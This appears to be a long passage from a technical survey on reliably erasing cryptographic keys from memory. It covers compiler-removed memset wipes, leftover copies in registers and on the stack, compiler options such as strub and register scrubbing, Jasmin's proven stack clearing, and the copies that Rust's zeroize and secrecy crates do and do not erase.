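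The disagreement over the simple compiler barrier, which omits the buffer's address, comes from the test programs. Yang and colleagues warned, based on a bug report, that Clang could delete the wipe despite this barrier. Daniel and colleagues could not reproduce the deletion. Their program passed the buffer's address to other functions, so Clang had to assume that the barrier's assembly code might access the buffer too. In the bug report, no other code had the address. Daniel and colleagues agree that the simple barrier is insecure, even though the wipe survived in their test. The GNU C Library's `explicit_bzero` also uses this barrier, but its caller passes in the address, so the compiler cannot assume that the buffer is private as long as it compiles the library separately.

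Yang and colleagues rated the weak-symbol technique as flawed because link-time optimization could delete the wipe. Daniel and colleagues found no deleted wipes with this technique, but the settings they list do not include link-time optimization, so their result does not contradict that rating. Neither study presents a binary in which link-time optimization deleted such a wipe. Libsodium, the project that relied on a weak symbol, is normally built without link-time optimization and lost no wipes. Developers who control the build can use the technique safely, but those who write libraries for others to compile cannot count on it.

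The studies also cover different kinds of memory. In the eleven projects, 28 of the 51 deleted wipes were of heap memory. Binsec/Rel does not support dynamic allocation, so its test programs cannot wipe a heap block before freeing it. Its clean results are therefore direct evidence only for buffers on the stack or at fixed addresses, although a barrier or a correct volatile loop should work the same way on the heap.

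### Firmware from a student competition

The newest compilers in the Binsec/Rel study, Clang 11.0.1 and GCC 10.2.0, are several years old, but its test framework is open source and anyone can add later versions. More recently, *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (Ma, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 entries to the 2023 and 2024 Embedded Capture the Flag competitions. In this contest, run by the research organization MITRE, student teams write secure firmware for a microcontroller (a small single-chip computer) and then attack one another's devices. The devices were a car lock with its key fob in 2023 and an insulin pump in 2024.

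Ma and colleagues name eight teams that wiped memory, without giving a total. In three teams' compiled firmware, many `memset` calls were missing:

| Team | `memset` calls in the source | Deleted by the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| T12 | 10 | 5 |
| T4 | 30 | 11 |
| T10 | 5 | 2 |

The compiler deleted 18 of 45 `memset` calls, or 40%. The share of wipes it deleted may be higher, because some of the calls only initialize a buffer, and the compiler usually has to keep those. One of T12's deleted calls should have cleared an AES key schedule from the stack, the same structure that would reveal the data key in the model server.

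The other five teams lost no wipes. Two used a function from the cryptographic library Monocypher that loops through a pointer to volatile data, and the survival of their wipes agrees with the Binsec/Rel results. Two others wrote in Rust and used the zeroize library. The fifth wrote its own wiping function, and the compiler replaced some of the longer wipes with `memset` calls but removed none.

Ma and colleagues also interviewed 22 participants. Some knew that compilers remove unnecessary code, but none had realized that they could remove a wipe. Members of two teams that had used `memset` at the end of functions learned of the problem only in the interview.

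Others doubted that wiping was worth the trouble. On a microcontroller, the program, its stored keys and its working memory share one address space, so an attacker who can read any address can read the stored keys. One participant thought that such an attacker "could probably do a lot worse" than read intermediate values. This objection is fair for keys that the device stores permanently, but it does not apply to a key that arrives from outside and is needed only briefly, or to a bug that exposes only part of the memory.

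The competitors were students early in their careers, not a sample of professional developers. However, the same mistake had appeared in OpenVPN and NSS seven years earlier, and the competition rewarded security above everything else.

### Preserving and checking wipes automatically

Because developers keep using `memset`, Yang and colleagues changed the compiler. Their version of Clang 3.9 keeps a dead store if it writes a constant value to a constant number of bytes and the variable is about to go out of scope without being read again. It needs no changes to the source code. On SPEC 2006, a standard set of performance tests, programs ran within 1% of their normal speed, which is about the variation between repeated runs. Even switching off dead store elimination altogether slowed no test by more than 2%.

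That rule, however, covers only wipes whose length is known at compile time, which excludes many wipes of heap blocks. One of the deleted wipes in Kerberos was `memset(key->data, 0, key->length)`, whose length is known only at run time. Under the published rule, the modified compiler would delete that wipe too.

Vu, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations*, let the programmer state which wipe has to stay. In their modified version of LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, `load_model` would end its work with the key like this:

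```c
memset(key, 0, sizeof key);
__builtin_io(__builtin_observe_mem(key));
```

The optimizer treats the inner function as reading the buffer and returning an unpredictable value. The outer function sends this value to an output operation, and a compiler must always preserve output. Because the output depends on the buffer's contents, which the `memset` sets, the optimizer has to keep the `memset`. In the last stage of compilation, the compiler removes both special functions and leaves only the wipe in the program.

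Vu and colleagues proved the method correct for a simplified programming language. They applied it to RSA encryption and decryption in the mbedTLS library, for an ARM microcontroller and a 64-bit Intel processor. To check the result, they stopped the optimized programs in a debugger at each marked point and compared the values with those from an unoptimized build. The wipes survived at all five optimization levels. The other simple way to keep a wipe is to compile without optimization. Across nine test programs with various kinds of protection, code produced with the method ran 1.2 to 12.6 times as fast as unoptimized code. Compiling the RSA programs took less than 10% longer than usual.

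Programmers can get a similar effect without a new compiler by adding an empty piece of assembly code that appears to use the value. In most of Vu and colleagues' tests, this produced identical machine code. They still prefer their own functions, because a future compiler would be allowed to inspect the assembly code and detect that it is empty. Both modified compilers protect only writes that the programmer put in the source code, so neither would have cleared the copy of `edx` that GCC left on the stack.

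Most developers have to use a standard compiler and inspect its output. Ma and colleagues recommend routinely checking the disassembled program, which is slow to do by hand. Zeroize-audit, a 2026 tool from the security company Trail of Bits, compares a program's source code with the compiler's intermediate code and the final assembly. This helps to locate the fault, because dead store elimination removes a wipe from the intermediate code, while a spilled register normally becomes visible only in the assembly.

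## Copies left in registers and on the stack

Two days after publishing *How to zero a buffer*, Percival wrote in *Zeroing buffers is insufficient* (2014) that he had been solving the wrong problem. He argued that when a program computes with a key, it almost certainly copies the key into registers and other parts of the stack. C gives the programmer no way to name those places, so a wipe function cannot clear them.

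### How a key reaches places that C cannot name

Some of these copies are register spills, which the compiler makes when a function such as `decrypt_weights` has more values in use than the processor has registers. Percival names GCC as a compiler that loads values into registers without checking how many are free and then has to spill them. Other copies come from the calling convention, the rules by which functions share registers. A function must restore certain registers before it returns, so before using them it saves their contents on the stack, including any secret the caller left in them. When the function returns, its whole frame (its section of the stack) stays in memory.

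*High-assurance zeroization* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an implementation of X25519, a common key-agreement algorithm, that declares 328 bytes of local variables. When compiled with GCC 10.2 at `-O3`, the function uses 464 bytes of stack. Some of the extra 136 bytes are padding, but most hold data that does not appear in the source code.

Percival's main example is AES-NI, a set of processor instructions that each carry out a round of AES. They work on the 16-byte XMM registers, which much ordinary code rarely touches, so a value may stay there for a long time. He writes that nearly every AES-NI implementation leaves the last round key in one of these registers. With AES-128, this exposes the whole key, because the last round key used in decryption is the original key, and an attacker can compute the original key from the last round key used in encryption.

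The model server uses AES-256, where any two neighbouring round keys are enough to recover the data key, while a single one reveals only half of it. A fast implementation may keep more than one round key in registers. All 15 would fit into the 16 XMM registers of an ordinary 64-bit x86 processor, with one left for the data.

Percival concluded that nobody can safely implement forward secrecy in C. Forward secrecy means that someone who breaks into a system later cannot decrypt earlier messages, which requires the old keys to have been erased. He asked compiler developers for a function attribute that would clear all the state a function had implicitly used. He thought this was feasible because compilers already track how much stack they allocate and preserve registers across calls.

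### A wipe that creates the copy it erases

A year later Zack Weinberg, who was adding `explicit_bzero` to the GNU C Library, found that the function could itself cause a copy. The example in Weinberg's *Compiler support for erasure of sensitive data* (2015) came from Florian Weimer, another developer of the library. A function obtains a 16-byte key as a structure of two 64-bit numbers and passes it to a second function. On 64-bit x86 the compiler produces roughly this:

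| Step | Without a wipe | With `explicit_bzero` |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the key | Arrives in registers `rax` and `rdx` | Same |
| Prepare to use it | Copy to `rdi` and `rsi` | Copy to `rdi` and `rsi`, **and write both halves to the stack** |
| Use it | Call the second function | Same |
| Finish | Return | Pass the stack address to `explicit_bzero`, then return |

`explicit_bzero` needs a memory address, and registers don't have addresses. The compiler therefore stores the key in memory, where this function would not otherwise have put it, and the wipe clears only that copy. The copies in registers survive until other code overwrites them. While the second function runs, anything that can read the stack can also read the key.

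This happens mainly to variables that the program has no other reason to keep in memory. The `key` buffer in `load_model` is in memory anyway, so wiping it creates no extra copy.

Weimer suggested a barrier that declares as many registers as possible to be overwritten. In the glibc mailing-list thread *explicit_bzero, again* (2015), Weinberg replied that this declaration would erase nothing. The compiler would spill any values the program still needs to the stack, creating another copy, and emit no instructions for the rest. Erasing the values requires code that writes zeros into the registers.

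Weinberg proposed marking a variable as `sensitive` and having the compiler clear every copy it had made, including partial ones. The hard part is deciding which derived values to clear, because a compiler that cleared everything derived from an encryption key would also erase the encrypted output. He had no time to build the feature himself.

He was also unsure how much registers matter. In the 2015 discussion archived by Sourceware, he said he knew of no exploit that had depended on data salvaged from registers, and he considered scratch space on the stack the bigger concern. An attacker who can only read memory can get a register's contents only if something saves them to memory, as GCC did with `edx` in the Binsec/Rel tests.

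### Clearing without help from the compiler

A program can overwrite the part of the stack that finished functions used. *Key Security*, a 2014 ticket by nickm for the anonymity network Tor, sketches a function that fills a 256 KiB local array with zeros. When called right after a cryptographic routine, the function occupies the same stretch of stack and overwrites what the routine left there. The compiler must not inline the function, and nickm warns against calling it too often.

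The array's size is hard to choose because the caller does not know how much of the stack the routine used. An array that is too small leaves secrets behind, and one that is too large can overflow the stack or, on a small device, overwrite other data. Arranz Olmos and colleagues report that the cryptographic library BearSSL nevertheless leaves this job to the application. GCC can print each function's stack use, but they knew of no library whose build system used those figures for wiping. The method also does not clear registers.

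A program can overwrite secrets left in registers and on the stack, without guessing where they are, by rerunning the computation on dummy data. The password-hashing code in musl does this, according to a participant in the discussion of Harmon's *Zero'ing Registers on Function Return* (2014), a proposal for a clearing attribute in Clang. After hashing the real password, the program hashes a test password with the same machine code, which uses the same registers and stack slots and so replaces the secret values with harmless ones. The second run also tests whether the compiler translated the algorithm correctly. This fails if the compiler removes the test run or inlines it with a different choice of temporaries, and Harmon wanted firmer guarantees.

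A separate stack makes the location of the residue known in advance. Rust's `zeroize_stack` library clears the stack this way. *Robust Constant-Time Cryptography* (Kolosick, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes RobustIsoCrypt, a compiler that also puts the stack in memory the rest of the program cannot read. It uses Intel's Memory Protection Keys, which let a program turn access to a memory region on or off with one instruction. Each call into the compiled library turns access on, moves to the protected stack, runs the routine, clears the scratch registers and turns access off again.

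The median overhead ranged from 0.07% to 1.11% across six kinds of algorithm, with stream ciphers measured on 4 KiB of data. A stream cipher call took about 116 to 143 extra cycles, or 31% for a one-byte message. Some authenticated ciphers slowed by up to 40%, and one key-exchange algorithm by around 400%. The residue may remain in the protected region, so a whole-machine memory image could still contain it.

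### Compiler options for registers and stack

In GCC and Clang, the option `-fzero-call-used-regs` clears call-used registers, which a function may overwrite without restoring, just before the function returns. The programmer chooses which of them to clear. According to *Register Scrubbing*, in the manual for GCC's Ada compiler, GNAT, `used` clears those the function has used and `all` clears every one. The setting `used-gpr` clears only the general-purpose registers the function has used.

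The Linux kernel has offered `used-gpr` as a build option since version 5.15. The patch that introduced it, Cook's *hardening* (2021), was meant partly to shorten the life of temporary values and partly to hinder return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together fragments of existing code. The patch reports that the number of usable fragments fell from 337,245 to 267,175 and that a parallel compilation test slowed by less than 1%. The kernel image grew by less than 1% on 64-bit x86 and by 5.5% on 64-bit ARM.

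Phoronix's *Benchmarking The Performance Impact Of Linux 5.15's Newest Protection* found that clearing registers when kernel functions return caused an average slowdown of 1.5% over 65 tests on an AMD desktop processor. Switching between tasks took about 11% longer in synthetic tests. A change to *cc-wrapper* made the same register-clearing setting available in Nixpkgs, a large collection of Linux packages.

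Neither would help with Percival's example, because `used-gpr` does not clear XMM registers. Cryptographic code needs `used` or `all`. Those settings still do not affect routines written in assembly, because the compiler does not generate their return sequence.

Clearing registers can prevent some leaks, since a later function can otherwise push a leftover key from a register onto the stack. Some people still doubt that the option is worth having. A reviewer of the paper *Clean the Scratch Registers* cannot imagine a single information leak that register clearing would prevent. Callahan (2026) argues more carefully, in *Cleaning costs, or, examining the OpenBSD -fret-clean flag*, that such measures do exactly what they promise without hindering a real attacker. He also reports that the Linux hardened project now advises against the kernel option. But his subject is ROP, and an option that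 protects poorly against ROP can still remove key material.

OpenBSD's `-fret-clean` adds an instruction after every call to erase the old return address. A return address is not a secret, but Callahan's measurements of the option help show how much clearing slows a program. When he ported it to FreeBSD, code grew by about 8% and realistic workloads ran up to 2% slower. A worst-case test ran 27% slower, although very few instructions were added. He suspects that the larger code fits the processor's caches less well, which would make the slowdown hard to predict.

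For the stack, GCC 14 introduced an attribute called `strub`, short for stack scrubbing. Oliva (2023), in *Introduce strub*, describes the design. For a function with the attribute, the compiled program does the following:

1. The caller sets up a watermark, a variable that records how far down the stack the function reaches, and passes it as a hidden argument.
2. The function updates the watermark according to its own stack use and runs normally.
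3. When the function returns or throws an exception, the caller overwrites the stack down to the watermark with zeros.

The hidden argument changes the function's interface, so every caller has to pass it. In `internal` mode, the compiler instead moves the function's body into a clone and turns the original into a wrapper that calls the clone and cleans up afterwards, so existing callers need no change. Programmers can also put the attribute on a variable to extend the clearing to functions that read it.

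By default, a `strub` function may call functions without the attribute. These do not update the watermark, so their frames can lie below the cleared area. A strict mode forbids such calls unless the programmer has marked the function as safe. This mode can be hard to comply with because compilers may insert calls themselves, such as a call to `memcpy` to copy a structure. `strub` does not clear registers, so a program needs both options. According to GNAT's *Stack Scrubbing*, Ada's secondary stacks, which hold values of variable size, are not cleared either.

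According to Botan's *stack_scrubbing.h* (2025), the cryptographic library uses the `internal` mode, but only with GCC 14 or later. Botan's *news.rst* says the feature is off by default, so whoever builds the library must turn it on. Even then, it clears only a small part of Botan's stack use. In version 3.11.1 it covered only the core functions of SHA-256, a hash algorithm, according to the header's documentation. Botan's developers also wrote a debugger script to check the result. In the sample run indexed by Searchfox, the script found 10,176 zero bytes where the hash function's frame had been.

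Go takes the decision away from individual functions with its `runtime/secret` package, which erases registers and stack for all code run inside it.

### The attacker in *High-assurance zeroization*

Arranz Olmos and colleagues assume an attacker who, when a cryptographic routine returns to the application, sees all registers, the processor flags and the part of the stack that the routine used. The attacker sees nothing when the routine's subroutines return, so a library has to clean up only once, when it returns to the application.

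They compared ten libraries with this standard, eight written in C or C++ and two in Rust. None met it, and none had claimed to. BearSSL and the Rust library *ring* wiped nothing. TinyDTLS and NSS used plain `memset`. The others wiped some buffers but missed copies further down the stack.

In libsodium's code for the cipher ChaCha20, the outer function wipes its 64-byte working state, which contains the key, with a carefully written wipe function. But the inner function that does the encryption has already copied the entire state into 16 local variables, and nothing clears those copies. OpenSSL's version did the same. Yet Yang and colleagues' study found that the compiler had removed no wipes from either library. Arranz Olmos and colleagues wrote a small program with a deliberate memory bug and used it to read complete keys left by libsodium.

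The maintainers of both libraries accepted the finding but did not consider it a vulnerability. Libsodium's maintainer said that overwriting all secrets was never a goal. OpenSSL's maintainers called it missing hardening and said they would probably accept a patch.

Whether a program needs this protection depends on the rest of its code. Kolosick and colleagues consider wiping temporary data unnecessary when the application is written in safe Rust, which rules out the usual memory bugs. Arranz Olmos and colleagues point out that C programs can call a Rust library such as *ring*, and a bug in the C code can then expose the data the library leaves behind. A core dump or a virtual machine snapshot contains that data whether the application is written in Rust or C.

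### How the Jasmin compiler clears the stack

Jasmin is a language for cryptographic code, close to assembly but with loops, functions and named variables. It forbids direct and indirect recursion, and its compiler always processes the whole program. The compiler can therefore calculate at compile time how much stack each routine could need, which makes exact clearing possible.

The compiler adds the clearing in these steps:

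1. It computes the frame size of every function and the alignment it requires.
2. It adds up frames along each chain of calls, which gives an upper bound for every *export function*, the kind that outside code can call.
3. It rounds the bound up to a multiple of the chunk it will clear at a time, from 1 to 32 bytes.
4. At the end of each export function, after restoring the stack pointer, it inserts code that writes zeros over the whole range.
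5. If the developer asks for it, it also clears the registers and flags.

In a small example from the paper, an export function with 4 bytes of local data calls an internal function with 1 byte. The internal function also needs 8 bytes for its return address, so its 9 bytes round up to 16. The export function's 4 bytes round up to 8. So the compiler has to clear 24 bytes in total, which takes three 8-byte writes.

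The compiler can clear the stack in a loop or write out each store in sequence ("unrolled"). If the processor guesses the outcome of a branch and runs ahead, an attacker who influences the guess could make it temporarily skip the loop and use the uncleared data. The compiler can prevent this by adding a fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait, or by using unrolled code, which has no branch to mispredict.

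### What the proof establishes

The proof is in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. It has two parts. Correctness says that the compiled routine computes the same result as the Jasmin source. Security concerns every memory address *p* that was not valid in the source program's initial state, which includes the stack space that the compiler adds:

after[*p*] = before[*p*]  or  after[*p*] = 0

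Here "before" and "after" refer to the memory contents when the routine starts and when it returns. At each such address, the attacker finds either what was already there or a zero, so the routine has left no new data. To prove this for the whole compiler, Arranz Olmos and colleagues also had to show that its other stages never write outside the stack range the compiler predicted.

The theorem does not guarantee a clean stack, since data left by earlier code may remain outside the range. Its formula also covers only memory, so the researchers inspected the generated assembly to confirm that it overwrites each register. They also tested the stack clearing by filling the relevant memory with pseudorandom data before each library call and checking for zeros afterwards. The machine-checked part does not cover parsing, type-checking or printing the final assembly. It also excludes the argument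 that clearing preserves Jasmin's protections against timing and speculative attacks, which the paper only sketches.

### What clearing costs

The benchmarks used Libjade, a library written in Jasmin, on an Intel Core i7-10700K. Each figure is a median from repeated batches of 10,000 runs and includes clearing the registers. The loop version includes the fence. A selection, in processor cycles:

| Routine | No clearing | Loop | Unrolled |
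|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20 (cipher), 128 bytes | 372 | 458 (+23.1%) | 398 (+7.0%) |
| ChaCha20, 16 KiB | 19,076 | 19,104 (+0.15%) | 19,144 (+0.36%) |
| Poly1305 (message authentication), 128 bytes | 172 | 228 (+32.6%) | 184 (+7.0%) |
| X25519 (key agreement) | 98,334 | 98,432 (+0.1%) | 98,304 (−0.03%) |
| Kyber512 (post-quantum key exchange), decapsulation | 27,984 | 28,886 (+3.2%) | 28,470 (+1.7%) |
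| Kyber768, decapsulation | 44,294 | 44,938 (+1.5%) | 44,756 (+1.0%) |

The large percentages come from very short routines, where 56 extra cycles are a third of the running time. According to the paper's abstract, the overhead is below 2% for everything except fast symmetric routines on short inputs, but the loop version of Kyber512 decapsulation exceeds that. Kyber768 decapsulation uses 19,552 bytes of stack, which the compiler's code clears at roughly 32 bytes per cycle. Tor's proposed 256 KiB array would have overwritten 13 times as much stack.

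Libjade's benchmarks do not include AES, but those for ChaCha20 give a rough estimate of the overhead for the model server. Decrypting 16 GB in pieces of 16 KiB takes about 977,000 calls. At 28 to 68 extra cycles per call, clearing the stack would add between 0.01 and 0.03 seconds to about 7.5 seconds of decryption on a 2.5 GHz processor, which is too little to justify leaving key residue there. The main drawback is that somebody has to write the cipher in Jasmin, whose compiler targets 64-bit x86 and, experimentally, one 32-bit ARM architecture.

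### Copies outside the proof

Arranz Olmos and colleagues leave the caller to wipe the routine's arguments. If `load_model` called a Jasmin cipher, it would still have to clear its own `key` buffer with `memset_explicit`. Swapping and hibernation can write the stack to disk while the routine is still running. Linux programs can keep memory out of swap with `mlock`, and security-critical systems may have to disable hibernation.

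When a signal arrives, the kernel interrupts the thread and saves all its registers, usually on the same stack just below the current frame, before running the program's signal handler. If the cipher is at its deepest point on the stack, the saved round keys land beyond the range that the compiler computed. `strub` and the dummy rerun have the same problem, which a participant in the 2014 Clang discussion pointed out for the rerun. A program can avoid it by blocking signals during the call.

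The kernel also saves a thread's registers whenever it gives the processor to another thread. This copy is in kernel memory, where no code in the process can clear it. The kernel normally overwrites it the next time it switches away from the same thread. Ordinary programs cannot read the copy, but an image of the whole machine can include it.

Writing zero to a register may not destroy the old value. Edelsohn (2015), replying in *Compiler support for erasure of sensitive data*, called the assumption that it does "delusionally naive". Modern processors have more physical registers than the instruction set defines. A write usually goes to a different physical register, and the old value stays in the previous one until the processor reuses it. Normal instructions cannot read that old value, so only an attack on the processor's internals could recover a key this way.

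## Rust: the zeroize crate, moved values and growing buffers

In C, an early return can skip a wipe. Rust largely removes this problem because a type can have a destructor, code that runs automatically when a value goes out of scope (is "dropped"), however the program leaves the function. If the key type's destructor wipes its bytes, `load_model` needs no explicit wipe. But the destructor wipes only the value's last location, and Rust programs often copy values between locations without showing it in the source code.

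The usual tool for wiping memory in Rust is zeroize, a crate (Rust's term for a library) from the RustCrypto project. Its source code shows exactly what it clears. The evidence about the copies it misses comes mostly from small demonstration programs, which show that a copy can survive but not how often this happens in released software.

### How zeroize clears a value

Version 1.9.0 came out on 12 June 2026, according to the change log in RustCrypto's *zeroize 1.9.0* (2026). The source code in docs.rs' *zeroize 1.9.0* wipes an integer in two steps:

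1. It writes a zero over the value with a volatile write, which the compiler must carry out.
2. It passes the value's address to a function called `optimization_barrier`.

On nine processor architectures, including x86 and ARM, the barrier is an empty piece of assembly code that receives the address, as in the Linux kernel's `memzero_explicit`. On other architectures, the source on docs.rs uses a volatile read and `black_box`, a hint to the compiler not to optimize around a value. Earlier versions used an atomic fence instead of the barrier. The introduction to RustCrypto's *Crate zeroize* is out of date, as it still describes the fence and includes a guarantee of "no inline assembly".

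Zeroize performs both steps on each element of an array in turn, so wiping a 32-byte key takes 32 single-byte writes, which is negligible. Wiping a 16 GB byte buffer this way would take 16 billion writes, or at least 6.4 seconds on a 2.5 GHz processor that makes one write per cycle.

newpavlov (2025), one of the crate's developers, wanted to replace the volatile writes with ordinary ones and rely on the barrier, so that the compiler could write more bytes at a time. Tony Arcieri, the crate's author, objected because `black_box` guarantees nothing and would be the only protection on some architectures. The volatile writes stayed.

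In the same discussion, Ralf Jung, who works on Rust's formal semantics, said that reliable wiping is formally impossible in Rust today. The crate's documentation guarantees that the compiler cannot remove the zeros it writes. Both statements can be true because the compiler must carry out a volatile write, but Rust lets it keep another copy of the value elsewhere.

In *Verifying Rust Zeroize with Assembly...including portable SIMD*, Draper (2024) compiled a type containing a short array to ARM machine code. When the type's destructor assigned zeros to the array, the compiler kept the write for four 32-bit numbers but removed it for four bytes. With zeroize 1.7.0, the machine code cleared all four bytes.

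The version with the dropped write kept the four bytes in a register and never stored them in memory, so there was nothing there to clear, although Draper treats the dropped write as a lost wipe. The zeroize version first stored three of the bytes on the stack and then overwrote them. Weinberg described the same effect for `explicit_bzero`, which can create the copy it erases. One register also still held a byte of the secret when the function returned.

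### Choosing when the wipe happens

A trait in Rust is a set of methods that a type can provide. The crate offers two traits and a wrapper:

| Item | What it does | Automatic wipe? |
|---|---|---|
| `Zeroize` | Provides the method `zeroize()`, which the program calls itself | No |
| `ZeroizeOnDrop`, declared by hand | Marks the type as one that wipes itself, but adds no code | Only if the developer also writes the destructor |
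| `ZeroizeOnDrop`, generated by the crate's macro | Adds the mark and a destructor that wipes each field | Yes, except for fields marked `skip` |
| `Zeroizing<T>` | Wraps an existing type, such as a 32-byte array | Yes |

The names are easy to confuse. A developer who derives only `Zeroize` gets a key type that compiles and has a working `zeroize()` method, but its values stay in memory when the program drops them.

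The documentation on docs.rs advises against giving a `zeroize()` method to types that always hold a secret. A program could call the method and keep using the key, which would now be 32 zeros that anyone can guess. Such types should wipe the secret only in their destructor, after which the compiler rejects further use.

### What zeroize_stack clears

Version 1.9.0 also added `zeroize_stack`, which uses the method nickm sketched for Tor. The function creates a local array of N zero bytes and passes its address to the barrier (source on docs.rs). It works on the program's ordinary stack, unlike the library of the same name, which runs code on a separate stack.

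The array occupies the stack just past the caller's frame, except for a few bytes used by the return address and padding. If `load_model` calls `decrypt_weights` and then `zeroize_stack::<65536>()`, the second call overwrites what the first one left in those 64 KiB. It does not clear registers, the local variables of `load_model` itself, or anything that `decrypt_weights` stored further down the stack.

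The developer has to estimate N, and stack use changes with compiler settings. The sensitive code must also be in its own function, which the compiler must not inline. Otherwise its temporary values end up in the caller's frame, which `zeroize_stack` skips. Rust's `#[inline(never)]` is only a hint, so the documentation calls the method "best effort" and recommends checking the compiled program where that is not enough.

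According to its documentation, the crate also does not clear registers, which would need assembly code or compiler support, and does not keep memory out of swap. It cannot rule out copies made by moves, stack spills or earlier reallocations, or leaks through processor flaws.

### A key that leaves its old address behind

A move transfers a value to a new owner, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. However, the move may copy the bytes to a new address and leave the original bytes in memory.

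The developer benma, who worked on the firmware of the BitBox02 hardware wallet, demonstrated this in 2020 with a four-byte key whose destructor calls `zeroize()`. One function creates the key and returns it, and the main program prints it and passes it to `drop()`. Printing the key's address at each stage gave three different results:

| Stage | Address ends in | After the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, inside the function | `0ba8` | Not examined |
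| Use in the main program | `0c90` | All four bytes of the key |
| Wipe in the destructor | `0c10` | Zeros |

Returning the key copied it once, and passing it to `drop()` copied it again. Rust runs the destructor only once, at the final address, because it treats the locations a value has moved out of as empty.

The copy that benma recovered came from the explicit call to `drop()`. If the key had gone out of scope instead, the destructor would have wiped it in place at `0c90`, although the copy made when it was created might still have survived. An optimizing compiler can remove some of these copies, but benma does not state the optimization level. benma also warns that the output may vary, because reading memory after a drop is undefined behaviour.

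In a second version, benma put the key in a `Box`, Rust's pointer to a heap block. Moves then copied only the pointer, so all three stages printed the same address, and the bytes there were zero at the end. Those final zeros are weak evidence of wiping on their own, since an allocator may write its bookkeeping over the start of a freed block, but the destructor had already printed zeros there before the program freed the block.

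### From stack to heap, and by value

Using a `Box` works only if the key does not pass through the stack on its way to the heap. Trail of Bits' *Rust memory zeroization* gives a short example with two leaks. Adapted to the model server, with a `DataKey` type that wipes itself on drop, it looks like this:

```rust
let key = DataKey { bytes: unwrap_key(wrapped) };
let stored = Box::new(key);                  // leak A
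decrypt_weights(&mut model, stored.bytes);   // leak B
```

In leak A, the program builds the key on the stack and then moves it to the heap. The destructor wipes the heap block, but the 32 bytes on the stack may remain. In leak B, `decrypt_weights` takes the key bytes by value instead of by reference. Its copy is a plain array with no destructor, so nothing wipes it.

Trail of Bits treats `ZeroizeOnDrop` as its first level of protection. It is common practice and takes little effort, but it stops neither leak. The second level restricts copying, and there are two ways to do this.

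**Pinning** is Rust's mechanism for promising that a value will stay at its address. If the type opts in and the program pins the key right after creating it, the compiler rejects the line with leak A. It still accepts the line with leak B, because reading the key's 32 bytes copies them without moving the pinned value.

**The secrecy crate** provides `SecretBox`, a heap container that wipes its contents on drop. The program has to call `expose_secret()` to read the secret. Printing the container for debugging shows a placeholder instead of the key. The program can still make the copy that causes leak B, but only next to a call to `expose_secret()`, which a reviewer can search for. Passing a reference to the exposed bytes avoids that copy, although the function that receives it may still spill parts of the key into memory as it runs.

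If a program builds a key in a local variable and then wraps it in `SecretBox`, a copy stays on the stack (leak A). The function `init_with_mut` avoids this by letting the program write the key directly into the heap block. Another function, `init_with`, documented in docs.rs' *secrecy 0.10.3*, builds the value locally and then tries to wipe the local copy.

| Protection | Leak A: stack to heap | Leak B: by value |
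|---|---|---|
| `ZeroizeOnDrop` | Possible | Possible |
| `ZeroizeOnDrop` and pinning | Does not compile | Possible |
| `SecretBox`, filled in place | Avoided | Possible, but visible in the code |

Older versions of the secrecy crate kept secrets on the stack. Version 0.10 moved them to the heap, according to the release notes on Rust Digger, and so dropped support for small devices that have no heap. The crate does not lock memory against swapping, according to *Crate secrecy* on docs.rs. It also cannot control the code that supplies the secret, and serde, the library most Rust programs use to parse structured data, may make additional copies, according to iqlusion's *secrecy 0.10.3*.

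Trail of Bits recommends its tool zeroize-audit for code at either of the first two levels. The third level is to end the process that handled the secret. This keeps other processes from reading the bytes, but the bytes can stay in RAM until something overwrites them.

The second level takes little work in the model server, because the data key appears in only a few lines of code. Ma and colleagues found no missing wipes in the two competition entries that used zeroize, but they were looking for deleted wipes and would not have noticed either of these leaks.

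### Buffers that grow

A heap buffer can leave copies of its contents in memory even if the program never moves it. Rust's `Vec`, a growable list, has a capacity, which is the number of elements that fit in its current block. When a full `Vec` needs to grow, it calls the allocator to get a larger block. The allocator may have to copy the contents to a new location and free the old block, which it does not wipe first.

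Suppose the server appends the 32-byte key to an empty `Vec` one byte at a time, and the allocator moves the buffer each time it grows:

| Byte appended | New capacity | Freed block contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | – |
| 9th | 16 | Bytes 1 to 8 of the key |
| 17th | 32 | Bytes 1 to 16 of the key |

Calling `zeroize()` on the finished `Vec` clears its whole capacity of 32 bytes, but the two freed blocks still hold its first 8 and first 16 bytes. The crate can't clear those blocks because it has no record of them.

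For this key the damage is limited, because nobody can feasibly guess the missing half. On 64-bit Linux with the GNU C Library, even the first 16 bytes are normally overwritten. The library's smallest block has room for 24 bytes, so the buffer does not need to move when it grows from 8 to 16 bytes, and when the allocator later frees that block, it writes bookkeeping data over the first 16 bytes.

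The risk is greater when the key is part of a longer message. Suppose a key service sends a 600-byte reply in which the key, encoded as 44 characters of text, starts at byte 101. A buffer that grows by doubling passes through capacities of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 bytes. If it moves each time it grows, the freed blocks of 256 and 512 bytes each contain the entire key, and 16 bytes of bookkeeping at the start of a block do not overwrite it.

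The fix is to reserve enough space before writing the first byte, for example with `Vec::with_capacity(1024)`, and never to exceed it. A boxed slice, `Box<[u8]>`, is safer still because its fixed length prevents reallocation. If the final size is unknown, the program can allocate the larger block itself, copy the data, and wipe the old block before freeing it. OpenBSD's `recallocarray` does this for C programs.

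C's `realloc`, which resizes a block of memory, has the same weakness. For a small block, the GNU C Library first tries to extend the block into free space after it. If it can't, it copies the contents elsewhere and frees the old block without wiping it. The caller can't control which happens, so a test that finds no leftover data may find some once the program's other allocations change.

Very large blocks behave differently on Linux, where the GNU C Library gets memory directly from the kernel above a threshold that starts at 128 KiB and can rise to 32 MiB. To enlarge such a block, `realloc` has the kernel map the same physical pages at a new address. This copies no bytes, so no old version remains. If a Rust or C program reads the 16 GB of weights into a buffer that grows this way, the freed blocks can hold at most the first 32 MiB of the file. C++'s standard `vector` doesn't use `realloc`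 and copies everything to a new block whenever it grows, so the last block it frees may contain several gigabytes of weights.

### Wipes that never run

Wiping in the destructor can fail because Rust does not guarantee that destructors run. A program can skip one deliberately with `mem::forget`, which Rust classes as a safe function, or with `Box::leak`, which keeps a heap value for the rest of the program's life. It can also skip one by accident when two reference-counted values point to each other and neither count reaches zero. Rust never runs destructors for values stored in global variables.

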